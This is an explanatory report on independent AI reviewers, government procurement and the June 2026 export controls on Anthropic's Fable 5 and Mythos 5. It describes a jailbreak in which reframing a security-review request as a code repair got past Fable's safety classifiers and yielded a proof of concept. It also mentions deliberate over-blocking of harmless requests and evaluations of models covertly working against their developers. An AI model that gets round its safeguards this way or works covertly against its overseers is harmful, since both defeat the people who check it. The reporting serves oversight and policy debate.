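# Political pressure on independent AI reviewers and the risk of procurement penalties for developers who hire critics

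## How outside AI reviews work and how governments buy AI

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini), often ask outsiders to check their work. An independent reviewer is a person or body outside the developer that tests or assesses its models, safeguards or security practices. A developer commissions a review when it asks for an assessment and gives access for it, whether or not it pays the reviewer. Independence means that the reviewer chooses the methods, reaches the findings and publishes them without control by the developer, a funder or the government. Developers give reviewers varying degrees of independence.

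Some government agencies buy AI models, and others oversee the companies that make them. An official who dislikes a reviewer may therefore be able to put pressure on the company that hired the reviewer. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly viewed an expert whom Anthropic had consulted as a "radical Democrat". That dispute concerned export controls, which are government limits on giving foreign persons access to a technology, and not a contract. It still raised the worry that a developer could lose government business because of the critic it chose.

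### One review from start to finish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, finished a review at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and published an unusual amount about how it went.

The review set out to determine how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. A review's scope limits what it can find, so a study of research speed cannot show whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

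METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held some fifteen interviews with staff, according to the blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in which developers meter use of a model). For a separate review, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works towards an answer.

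Testing often means trying to make a model misbehave, or measuring how well it does something dangerous. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments in areas including deception, long autonomous tasks and offensive hacking. At Anthropic, METR mostly analysed data. It estimated that scores on the company's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR settled on "around twice", but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

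A spread that wide leaves a lot to judgement, so the draft stage matters. At that stage, the developer reads or hears the findings, corrects mistakes and argues against points it disputes. It may also change its own documents in response. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it worked from a version with five passages that the public could not see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic also shared a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic then planned changes to the report. METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews together, with an appendix on the differences, so that readers could see what changed after Anthropic responded.

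The autumn review shows how much a developer can redact. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and includes a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

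METR published on November 5 and released a companion piece the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it partly disagrees with the company. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So the power to redact evidence did not stop METR from publishing an unwelcome conclusion, but it meant that outsiders had to take much of the acceleration estimate on trust.

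### Who the reviewers are

METR is one kind of reviewer among several, and they differ most in who pays them and who can cut them off.

| Reviewer | Who pays | Who can end the access |
|---|---|---|
| Paid security consultant | The developer | The developer, under the contract |
| Unpaid expert asked for an opinion | Nobody, though an employer usually pays the expert's salary | The developer, at any time |
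| Nonprofit evaluator | Donors, foundations, some public bodies | The developer |
| Embedded evaluator | Donors or the developer, depending on the organisation | The developer |
| Government testing body | Taxpayers | The developer or the government, where the agreement is voluntary |

A security consultant's contract usually sets the scope, the fee and what the consultant may publish. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract, seen by Reuters, between an AI lab and an evaluation firm. Its terms can bar the firm from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. An unpaid expert may have much less in writing. For example, a developer might send a professor a technical report, and she might reply with her opinion. She has no fee to lose, but she may have no agreement that protects her right to speak, and anyone who wants to pressure her can go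 to her employer.

METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It relies on donations from individuals and philanthropies and on support from public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. METR does accept model access and tokens from the companies, and it could not do most of its evaluation work without them. Apollo Research, another specialist evaluator, tests models for deception and sabotage, often before their release. Its *Scheming research* page lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that compared it with earlier models.

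These arrangements used to be much looser. METR staff wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that their early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be called an audit. They did it under a confidentiality agreement, with no right to disclose findings outside the labs and no formal expectation that the results would affect a release.

An embedded evaluator has continuing, employee-like access inside a developer. Quite different kinds of organisations can fill this role. Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm, through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each side expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, although it would prefer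 pooled or government funding, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture is also a major customer of the company it evaluates, with the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

Government testers, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart, have also mostly worked by invitation. The two governments' institutes ran their first joint test in 2024, on a version of Claude, and the American institute took part under a voluntary agreement with Anthropic, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*.

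The developer appears in every row of the table's last column. The blogger SE Gyges makes this point a central complaint in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also objects to METR's size and its ties to AI companies. The description of METR's authority seems right, and it means that a government can end a review by persuading the developer, without acting against the reviewer.

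### The terms of late 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators employee-like access so they could check its safety commitments and report incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar pledge.

The White House took up outside review later that month. On September 29 President Trump signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers. Each company is to:

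1. run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
2. give an internal team the job of making sure those controls work;
3. bring in an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same thing;
4. have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes what they turn up.

None of this is legally binding. The accord imposes no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, and it contains no detailed testing standards or list of auditors. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it.

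The president has now endorsed outside auditors in general, but without a list of auditors, officials are still free to object to any particular one. In *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Eastland described the accord as a change in posture. Administration officials had been sceptical of the groups best suited to such reviews because of the groups' supposed ideological leanings, particularly their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

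Meanwhile, the developers and evaluators were negotiating over who would control what was published. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control. One idea under discussion was to have lab employees watch the embedded teams at work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

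Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only within narrow categories, which Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes as fixed in advance. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content. METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the team's work.

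Most evaluators get less access than METR. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes a three-tier system. Evaluators on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started on this tier. Evaluators on the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is on the top tier, which adds employee-like access.

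The November report on research speed did not come out of this scheme. McCandlish described it as an older, separate project, which fits the much broader redaction right that Anthropic used in it. METR and Anthropic were working under two sets of rules in the same weeks, so readers can learn little from the fact that METR reviewed something unless they know the terms of the review.

OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, and the AI research organisations Transluce and Goodfire. Each gets the access its assessment needs, which can include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo's part is the best documented, through extracts that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A team of six will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers,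 and will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose that. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the deal falls short of Altman's pledge, because assessors whose access depends on the task have less access than an employee.

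### How a US agency buys AI

A federal purchase starts with an office that needs something and has money from Congress to spend on it. That office describes the need and looks at what the market offers. A contracting officer then decides how to buy it. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for buying, the usual method is a competition in which the agency publishes its requirements and the criteria for judging offers, companies submit proposals, and officials score them against those criteria. Agencies often skip most of this by ordering under an existing contract, such as the catalogue of pre-negotiated terms run by the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. The Defense Department can also use "other transactions", which are agreements outside most of the ordinary rules. In mid-2025 it made agreements worth up to $200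 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

Before awarding a contract, the contracting officer must find the supplier "responsible", meaning that it can do the work and has a satisfactory record of performance and integrity. The officer must also check that no agency has excluded the supplier from government business. A separate official decides whether the software is secure enough to run on the agency's systems. After the award, the agency can usually decline to extend the contract, or end it early for its own convenience without showing that the supplier did anything wrong.

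Many agencies have no contract with the developer. They buy a model through a reseller, as one service among many on a cloud platform such as Amazon's or Google's, or as a component in a system that a contractor such as Palantir builds for them. In the last case, the contractor holds the contract, so an agency that wants to stop using the model can tell the contractor to replace it, and the developer may hear about it second-hand.

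The contracting officer formally makes the decision, since only that officer can commit the government to a contract. But the office that wants the tool, the security officials and the agency's leadership all shape the result, and the White House sets the purchasing policy they work under. An objection to a company can arise at any of these points, and one raised early, while an office is still working out what it needs, may leave no record.

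### Customer, regulator and tester

Different laws give these jobs to different offices, but they all answer to the president. The Commerce Department houses both CAISI, which tests models, and the bureau that administers export controls. The Defense Department and the General Services Administration do much of the buying.

In one week in early August 2026, the government dealt with AI companies as both regulator and customer. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House convened OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss the regulation of frontier models. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures*, described companies pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts. Even without a threat, a company that hopes to sell to the government and expects the government to regulate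 it will pay attention when an official complains about its choice of reviewer.

Showing that a reviewer was pressured takes different evidence from showing that a developer was punished for choosing that reviewer. A reviewer was pressured if an official tried to get the reviewer to change, withhold or abandon the work, or tried to get the developer to drop the reviewer. Showing punishment requires an adverse official act, such as a lost order or a new restriction, and a reason to think the official acted because of the developer's choice.

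Pressure on a reviewer and punishment of the developer who hired him can each happen without the other. Suppose an official complains to a company that its reviewer is a partisan, and the company quietly drops him and keeps its contracts. Or suppose an agency lets a contract lapse a month after a critical report, citing the price, and nobody contacts the reviewer. Whether the developer was punished depends on whether price was a pretext, a lawful reason given to hide another one, and the timing alone cannot show that.

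## What happened when Anthropic consulted an outside expert in June 2026

Within three days in June 2026, the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline, and Axios reported that the administration saw the outside expert Anthropic had consulted about them as a partisan. The order of events is mostly evidence against some commentators' conclusion that the government was punishing Anthropic for its choice of reviewer.

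The models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, they share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

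### The record, day by day

Much of this record comes from officials and company insiders whom reporters did not name, so each entry gives its source.

- June 9: Anthropic released both models, by its own account. Over the next two days, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak of Fable 5 (a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards), and Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, give no specific source for Amazon's part.
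- June 11: Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. He added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him. Two unnamed people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan this. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.
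- June 12, daytime: Officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable, an unnamed official told Axios. An unnamed Anthropic source described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on President Trump's instructions to tell him that a letter was coming. That detail comes from an unnamed US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).
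- June 12, 5:21 p.m.: Lutnick's letter arrived. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own staff. The time comes from the company itself, in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter.
- June 12, about 10 p.m.: Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Amodei had called Lutnick back after realising that the letter would have this effect, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to the same unnamed US official.
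- June 13: David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote on X under his own name that Amodei had called the jailbreak no serious risk and refused to fix it. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported the post.
- June 14: Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, published her reading of Amazon's report under her own name. The firm's blog index, Moussouris's *Insights*, gives this date, although some press reports put the post on Monday, June 15. Also on June 14, a group of security experts sent the government an open letter asking it to lift the controls.
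- By June 15: Axios' *They screwed us* reported that the administration viewed the expert Anthropic had consulted as a "radical Democrat". Axios attributed the phrase to no named person.
- June 16: Talks in Washington ended with the controls still in place, according to Herrera and Nolan, who name no source.
- June 26: Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions. Reporters saw the letter, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes it.
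- June 30: The government lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic announced this itself and restored Fable 5 the next day.

### What Amazon found, and why Moussouris called it normal use

Moussouris described the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known security flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it repaired the code when asked to. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

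Moussouris considered this everyday work for defenders. Software maintainers have to find a vulnerability, patch it and check that the patch works. She argued that Anthropic could not remove Fable's ability to find flaws without making it worse at fixing code, because a model cannot fix a flaw it cannot find. She called the controls hasty and misguided. The Decoder quotes an earlier LinkedIn post in which she called them "an own goal".

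Her description omits that in one case, according to Anthropic, the model also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Security workers call this a proof of concept, and it can look much like a patch test, because the obvious way to check a repair is to try the attack again. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the open letter, told Axios in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that proofs of concept help defenders but can also give attackers a blueprint. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, likewise noted that an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses. So officials had some reason to see an offensive use in it, though it is harder to say how much an attacker would have gained.

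Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but anyone with the report and access to those models could repeat the test.

The open letter made much the same claim about other models. Stamos's group addressed it to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to SC Media. It had more than 40 signatures by Sunday evening and later nearly 150. Signers included Sophos's chief executive, Joe Levy, and the computer scientist Paul Vixie. They argued that the government had taken the best tools away from defenders, while attackers could keep using other models. But the letter is weaker evidence about Amazon's report than the number of signatures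 suggests. Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the report and that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had. Stamos had at least spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

Anthropic also said Fable had refused a fairly harmless request because the company had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that someone who slipped past them would usually reach only innocent material. Anthropic believes Amazon's researchers got only into this safety margin. It added that internal and outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. An official could still reasonably worry that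 if one rewording worked, a more dangerous one might too.

Moussouris was well qualified to assess this. She created the first bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws) at Microsoft and the Pentagon, co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, and had served on the government's Cyber Safety Review Board. She also spent years on the US expert group that renegotiated the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use technology. The agreement's 2013 wording on "intrusion software" had accidentally covered ordinary defensive work, and the group eventually won exemptions for that work. When the dispute broke out, she sat on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, the department that imposed the controls on Anthropic.

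She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), although some of the coverage described Anthropic as having hired her. She was not a detached observer, because her firm sells help with managing vulnerabilities and by June 15 she was campaigning against the controls as well as assessing the report behind them.

### The government's case

Officials had been worried about Anthropic before Amazon called. The White House told Axios that the administration had first threatened the company with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos.

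According to Washington Post reporting relayed by Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Other outlets suggested the firm was SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm once the government asked.

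It is unclear how much this concern mattered on June 12. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that it was part of the reason for the controls. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of government systems, had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. An unnamed US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests after Amazon's warning. Axios gives no results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests found anything Amazon had not. Still, the government was not relying entirely on Amazon's complaint, and Amazon, though a rival, had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

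An official also responded to the point about other models, telling Axios that the administration did not see them as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that reasoning, a weakness in Fable's safeguards matters more than the specific flaws the researchers found through it, because the safeguards restrict access to a more capable model. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also said that Mythos had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

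The sharpest accusation, which Sacks made under his own name, was that Anthropic refused to act. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company initially said the problem was "not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. According to IAPP, a senior White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging". A source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the problem.

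These accounts differ less than they seem to. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and it kept both models online until the letter came. It clearly declined to withdraw them voluntarily, but whether it also refused to fix the flaw remains disputed. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute, and it complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

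The two sides also disagree about what happened before the launch. Anthropic told Axios that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. A source close to the company made a weaker claim, telling Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times and heard no objection.

### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. According to the unnamed US official in Axios' later account, they wanted to show that the company had already dealt with the problem. The NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, judged the first changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more.

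The main technical result was a new classifier trained to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable now rejects harmless requests more often during routine coding. Moussouris was right that a fix would get in defenders' way, but her claim that no meaningful fix existed was too strong for this one technique.

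Lutnick's June 26 letter covered only Mythos 5. It allowed Anthropic to supply the model to institutions on an approved list, and to foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions for four more days.

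Lutnick tied his decision to lift the remaining controls to promises from Anthropic. In a letter that Reuters saw and DW summarises, he wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

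Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. It promised designated government partners early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, so they could test the models and the safeguards before release. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research, and pledged to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks.

The company also started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. There was no agreed scale in June, so Moussouris and the officials could look at the same behaviour and come to opposite conclusions about how serious it was.

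### Did choosing Moussouris cause the controls?

Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* argued that the administration had shut the models down because Anthropic had asked Moussouris to review the jailbreak and Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official whom Trump fired in 2020, had then mentioned her favourably. Kahn was more cautious, but read Axios as suggesting that Moussouris's involvement might have "precipitated the export controls".

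Both outlets relied on the same Axios article, which does not support their claim. Axios wrote that the optics "added fuel to the fire" after the models had gone dark. Techdirt's quotation of the passage lacks the opening words about the models going dark. Techdirt may have cut them, or Axios may have added them later, and a later addition would help explain why two outlets made the same mistake. Even without those words, the order of events is fairly clear. Axios mentions Anthropic's blog post dismissing the Amazon report, then says the company enlisted the expert. Anthropic published that post after Lutnick's letter arrived.

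Moussouris may have had the paper before June 12, based on her own account. She wrote that Anthropic had "recently" shared it with her privately and that nobody had expected export controls. Anthropic could have sent it by then, since Amazon had already warned the company about the jailbreak. Axios elsewhere places her arrival "during the spat", which could fit either version. Axios also quoted her in its article on the shutdown, but it updated that article after publication, so the quotation does not show when she received the paper. She could have received it at any point from shortly after Fable's release to the weekend of June 13.

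Her involvement could have caused the controls only if someone in the government knew about it before 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The detailed accounts of that day's calls mention Amazon, the jailbreak and Anthropic's attitude, but not her. According to the White House, the threat of export controls was already a couple of weeks old by then.

The possibility that her involvement made the controls last longer is harder to rule out. The talks stalled on June 16, soon after the remark appeared, and people who felt that Anthropic had made the dispute worse may have been in no hurry to settle. But the obstacles officials described were technical. Neither letter's reported terms restrict whom Anthropic may consult, and the company got its models back by changing a classifier and promising the government more access.

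Politics may have influenced the decision even if Moussouris played no part in it. In February, during a separate dispute with the Pentagon, Trump had called Anthropic "radical left" and "woke", according to The National. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, accepts that some frontier models may need export restrictions. But in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, he said the administration's open hostility to the company raised serious questions about the administration's motive. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. If Warner's suspicion is right, the target was Anthropic itself, and choosing a different reviewer would not have prevented the decision.

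The remark about Moussouris is still a clear case of dismissing a reviewer for her supposed politics. The Axios article contains no objection to her technical reading and no evidence that her politics had affected it. Axios quoted the phrase without saying who used it, so readers cannot tell how senior the speaker was or how widely colleagues shared the view. The article also does not establish that Anthropic was penalized for consulting her.

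### Moussouris afterwards

Moussouris kept writing about government policy, publishing an assessment of a new federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities in July, and she continued to post on Luta Security's blog after that. Her biography under a post from early July still listed her seat on the Commerce Department's advisory committee, which suggests the department had not removed her in the first weeks after the remark. She or her firm could still have lost work without any public sign of it.

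Luta Security's early July post, *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, mostly criticised Anthropic's fix. Moussouris welcomed the models' return, but objected that Fable now routed ordinary debugging to a weaker model, and that most of the organisations this would hurt would never qualify for Mythos.

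## How to tell a political objection to a reviewer from a legitimate one

When someone in the administration reportedly dismissed Katie Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", the objection was easy to judge, because nothing remains of it without the party label. Most objections are harder. An official may dislike a reviewer's politics and also be right that the reviewer has a conflict of interest, meaning a financial, personal or institutional tie that could bias the work. Another official may act for political reasons and never mention them. Five questions help, in this order:

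1. Does the objection concern the reviewer's competence, ties or method, or the reviewer's opinions and party?
2. Does the official apply the same standard to reviewers on the other side?
3. Has anyone answered the findings?
4. Did the official give the reason before or after the findings were known?
5. Does the remedy fit the concern, or is the official excluding someone when disclosure or a second reviewer would do?

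The content of the objection comes first because nobody can test whether a reason is sincere without knowing what it is. The remedy comes last because it matters whatever the motive. Even an honest official with a valid concern can do damage by removing a reviewer when a brief disclosure would have been enough.

### What each answer proves

Officials can object to a reviewer of any party for lacking skill, using a bad method or having ties that could bias the review, and other people can check whether they are right. An official who objects to a reviewer's party is assuming that its supporters cannot do honest work. But a checkable objection can still be politically motivated. AI evaluation is a small field in which many people have worked together, so an official with a political motive can usually find a tie to complain about. A reviewer's opinions are sometimes relevant too, because one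 who declared a model unsafe before testing it has given people a reason to doubt the test, whatever her party.

Comparing reviewers usually gives the best evidence of motive. Suppose two reviewers take money from a developer's investors, and an official objects only to the one who criticised the president. The money is probably not the real reason. But it can be hard to find two reviewers who match that closely. Enforcement agencies also take cases one at a time and may reasonably start with the worst. And a rule that treats everyone alike on paper can mostly affect one side, as when a new government removes everyone its predecessor appointed.

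An official who can show that a review is wrong will normally do so, so an attack on the reviewer that doesn't dispute the review suggests a political objection. But the official may have not addressed the findings because they are secret or unfinished, or because nobody at the agency can check them. A detailed reply doesn't rule out a political motive either, since an official can rebut a report and also punish its author.

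The timing of an objection helps because an official cannot be reacting to findings that don't exist yet. A complaint about a tie that was already public is more believable when the developer first names the reviewer than the day after a critical report. But officials can guess what a reviewer will find and act early to prevent it, and some conflicts of interest do come to light late.

A remedy that goes further than the objection requires is grounds for suspecting a political motive, but not proof of one, because officials also overreact out of haste or caution. Disclosure is enough to deal with many ties. A conflicted person can also step aside from part of the work, and a second reviewer can repeat a disputed test. Exclusion makes sense when nothing milder would work, for instance if the reviewer took a bribe. A penalty on people whom the official has not accused of anything is the hardest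 to explain innocently.

### Dan Kaszeta's social media posts

Officials rarely put a political reason in writing, but British officials did in April 2023, under a Conservative government. Dan Kaszeta, an expert on nerve agents, was due to speak in London at a government-hosted conference on destroying chemical weapons. Officials checked his social media, where he had criticised Brexit and the government's asylum policy, and cancelled the invitation. In an email quoted in the BBC's *Government to change controversial impartiality guidance on speakers*, they told him that the check had found "material that criticises government officials and policy", and that they had cancelled for this reason, not because they doubted his technical insight.

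Kate Devlin, a professor who works on AI, said that officials had barred her from an event about women in technology because she had criticised the government's Online Safety Bill. That reason almost completely answers the question of whether the objection was to her opinions. It also suggests an uneven standard, because a check for criticism of the government will pass all of its supporters.

The government had a legitimate aim. Jeremy Quin, the responsible minister, said the guidance was meant to stop civil servants from inviting people with extremist views, because doing so could call the civil service's impartiality into question. But criticism of Brexit is not extremism, and few people at a talk on disposing of nerve agents would have thought the civil service was taking sides on Europe. The hosts could have addressed any such worry by announcing that speakers were giving their own views.

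According to Leigh Day's *Government axes guidance* (2023), an account by Kaszeta's own law firm, government lawyers first said officials had relied on guidance from 2021, and later admitted they had used a different document from 2022, which the government had never published. A change of explanation like this counts against the official, because people who acted on a rule should know which rule they used.

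In July the conference's host, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, apologised in a letter that Kaszeta read out on LBC. The laboratory blamed the "misapplication" of guidance that covered only events for Cabinet Office staff. Quin withdrew both documents on July 19, and Kaszeta (2023) later wrote on his fundraising page that the government had retracted 15 such policies.

The government apologised and admitted applying a rule to the wrong event, but it still maintained that the rule was lawful. No judge decided whether it was, because Kaszeta's case ended when the government withdrew the policy, Columbia Journalism Review reported. Kaszeta complained that other people officials had blocked got no apology. Still, the email leaves little doubt that officials excluded him for his opinions. He lost a speaking slot, but nobody penalised an organisation for working with him.

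### Chris Krebs and his employer

President Trump's April 2025 memorandum on Chris Krebs extended to Krebs's employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, where he was chief intelligence and public policy officer. In his first term, Trump had appointed Krebs as the first director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). He fired Krebs by tweet in November 2020, after Krebs vouched for the security of the election Trump had lost, according to CRN's *Trump Revokes Security Clearance For Former CISA Director Chris Krebs*.

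In the White House's *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, Trump directed agencies to revoke any security clearance Krebs held, and to suspend clearances at "entities associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne" until they had reviewed whether those clearances were in the national interest. He also ordered a review of Krebs's conduct in government and of everything CISA had done in the previous six years.

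Most of the stated reasons concern conduct. Trump accused Krebs of using CISA to press social media companies to suppress conservative views, which, if true, would be a fair reason to investigate an official of any party. But Trump also accused Krebs of misconduct for having "falsely and baselessly denied that the 2020 election was rigged and stolen". Assessing the election's security was part of Krebs's job, so Trump was treating a professional finding as an offence. He called the finding false but offered no evidence against it, and he referred to serious vulnerabilities in voting machines without identifying any.

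The order of events also suggests that the objection was political. Trump imposed the penalty more than four years after the finding, and only then told officials to look for wrongdoing. An administration that had discovered a real abuse would probably have investigated before imposing a penalty.

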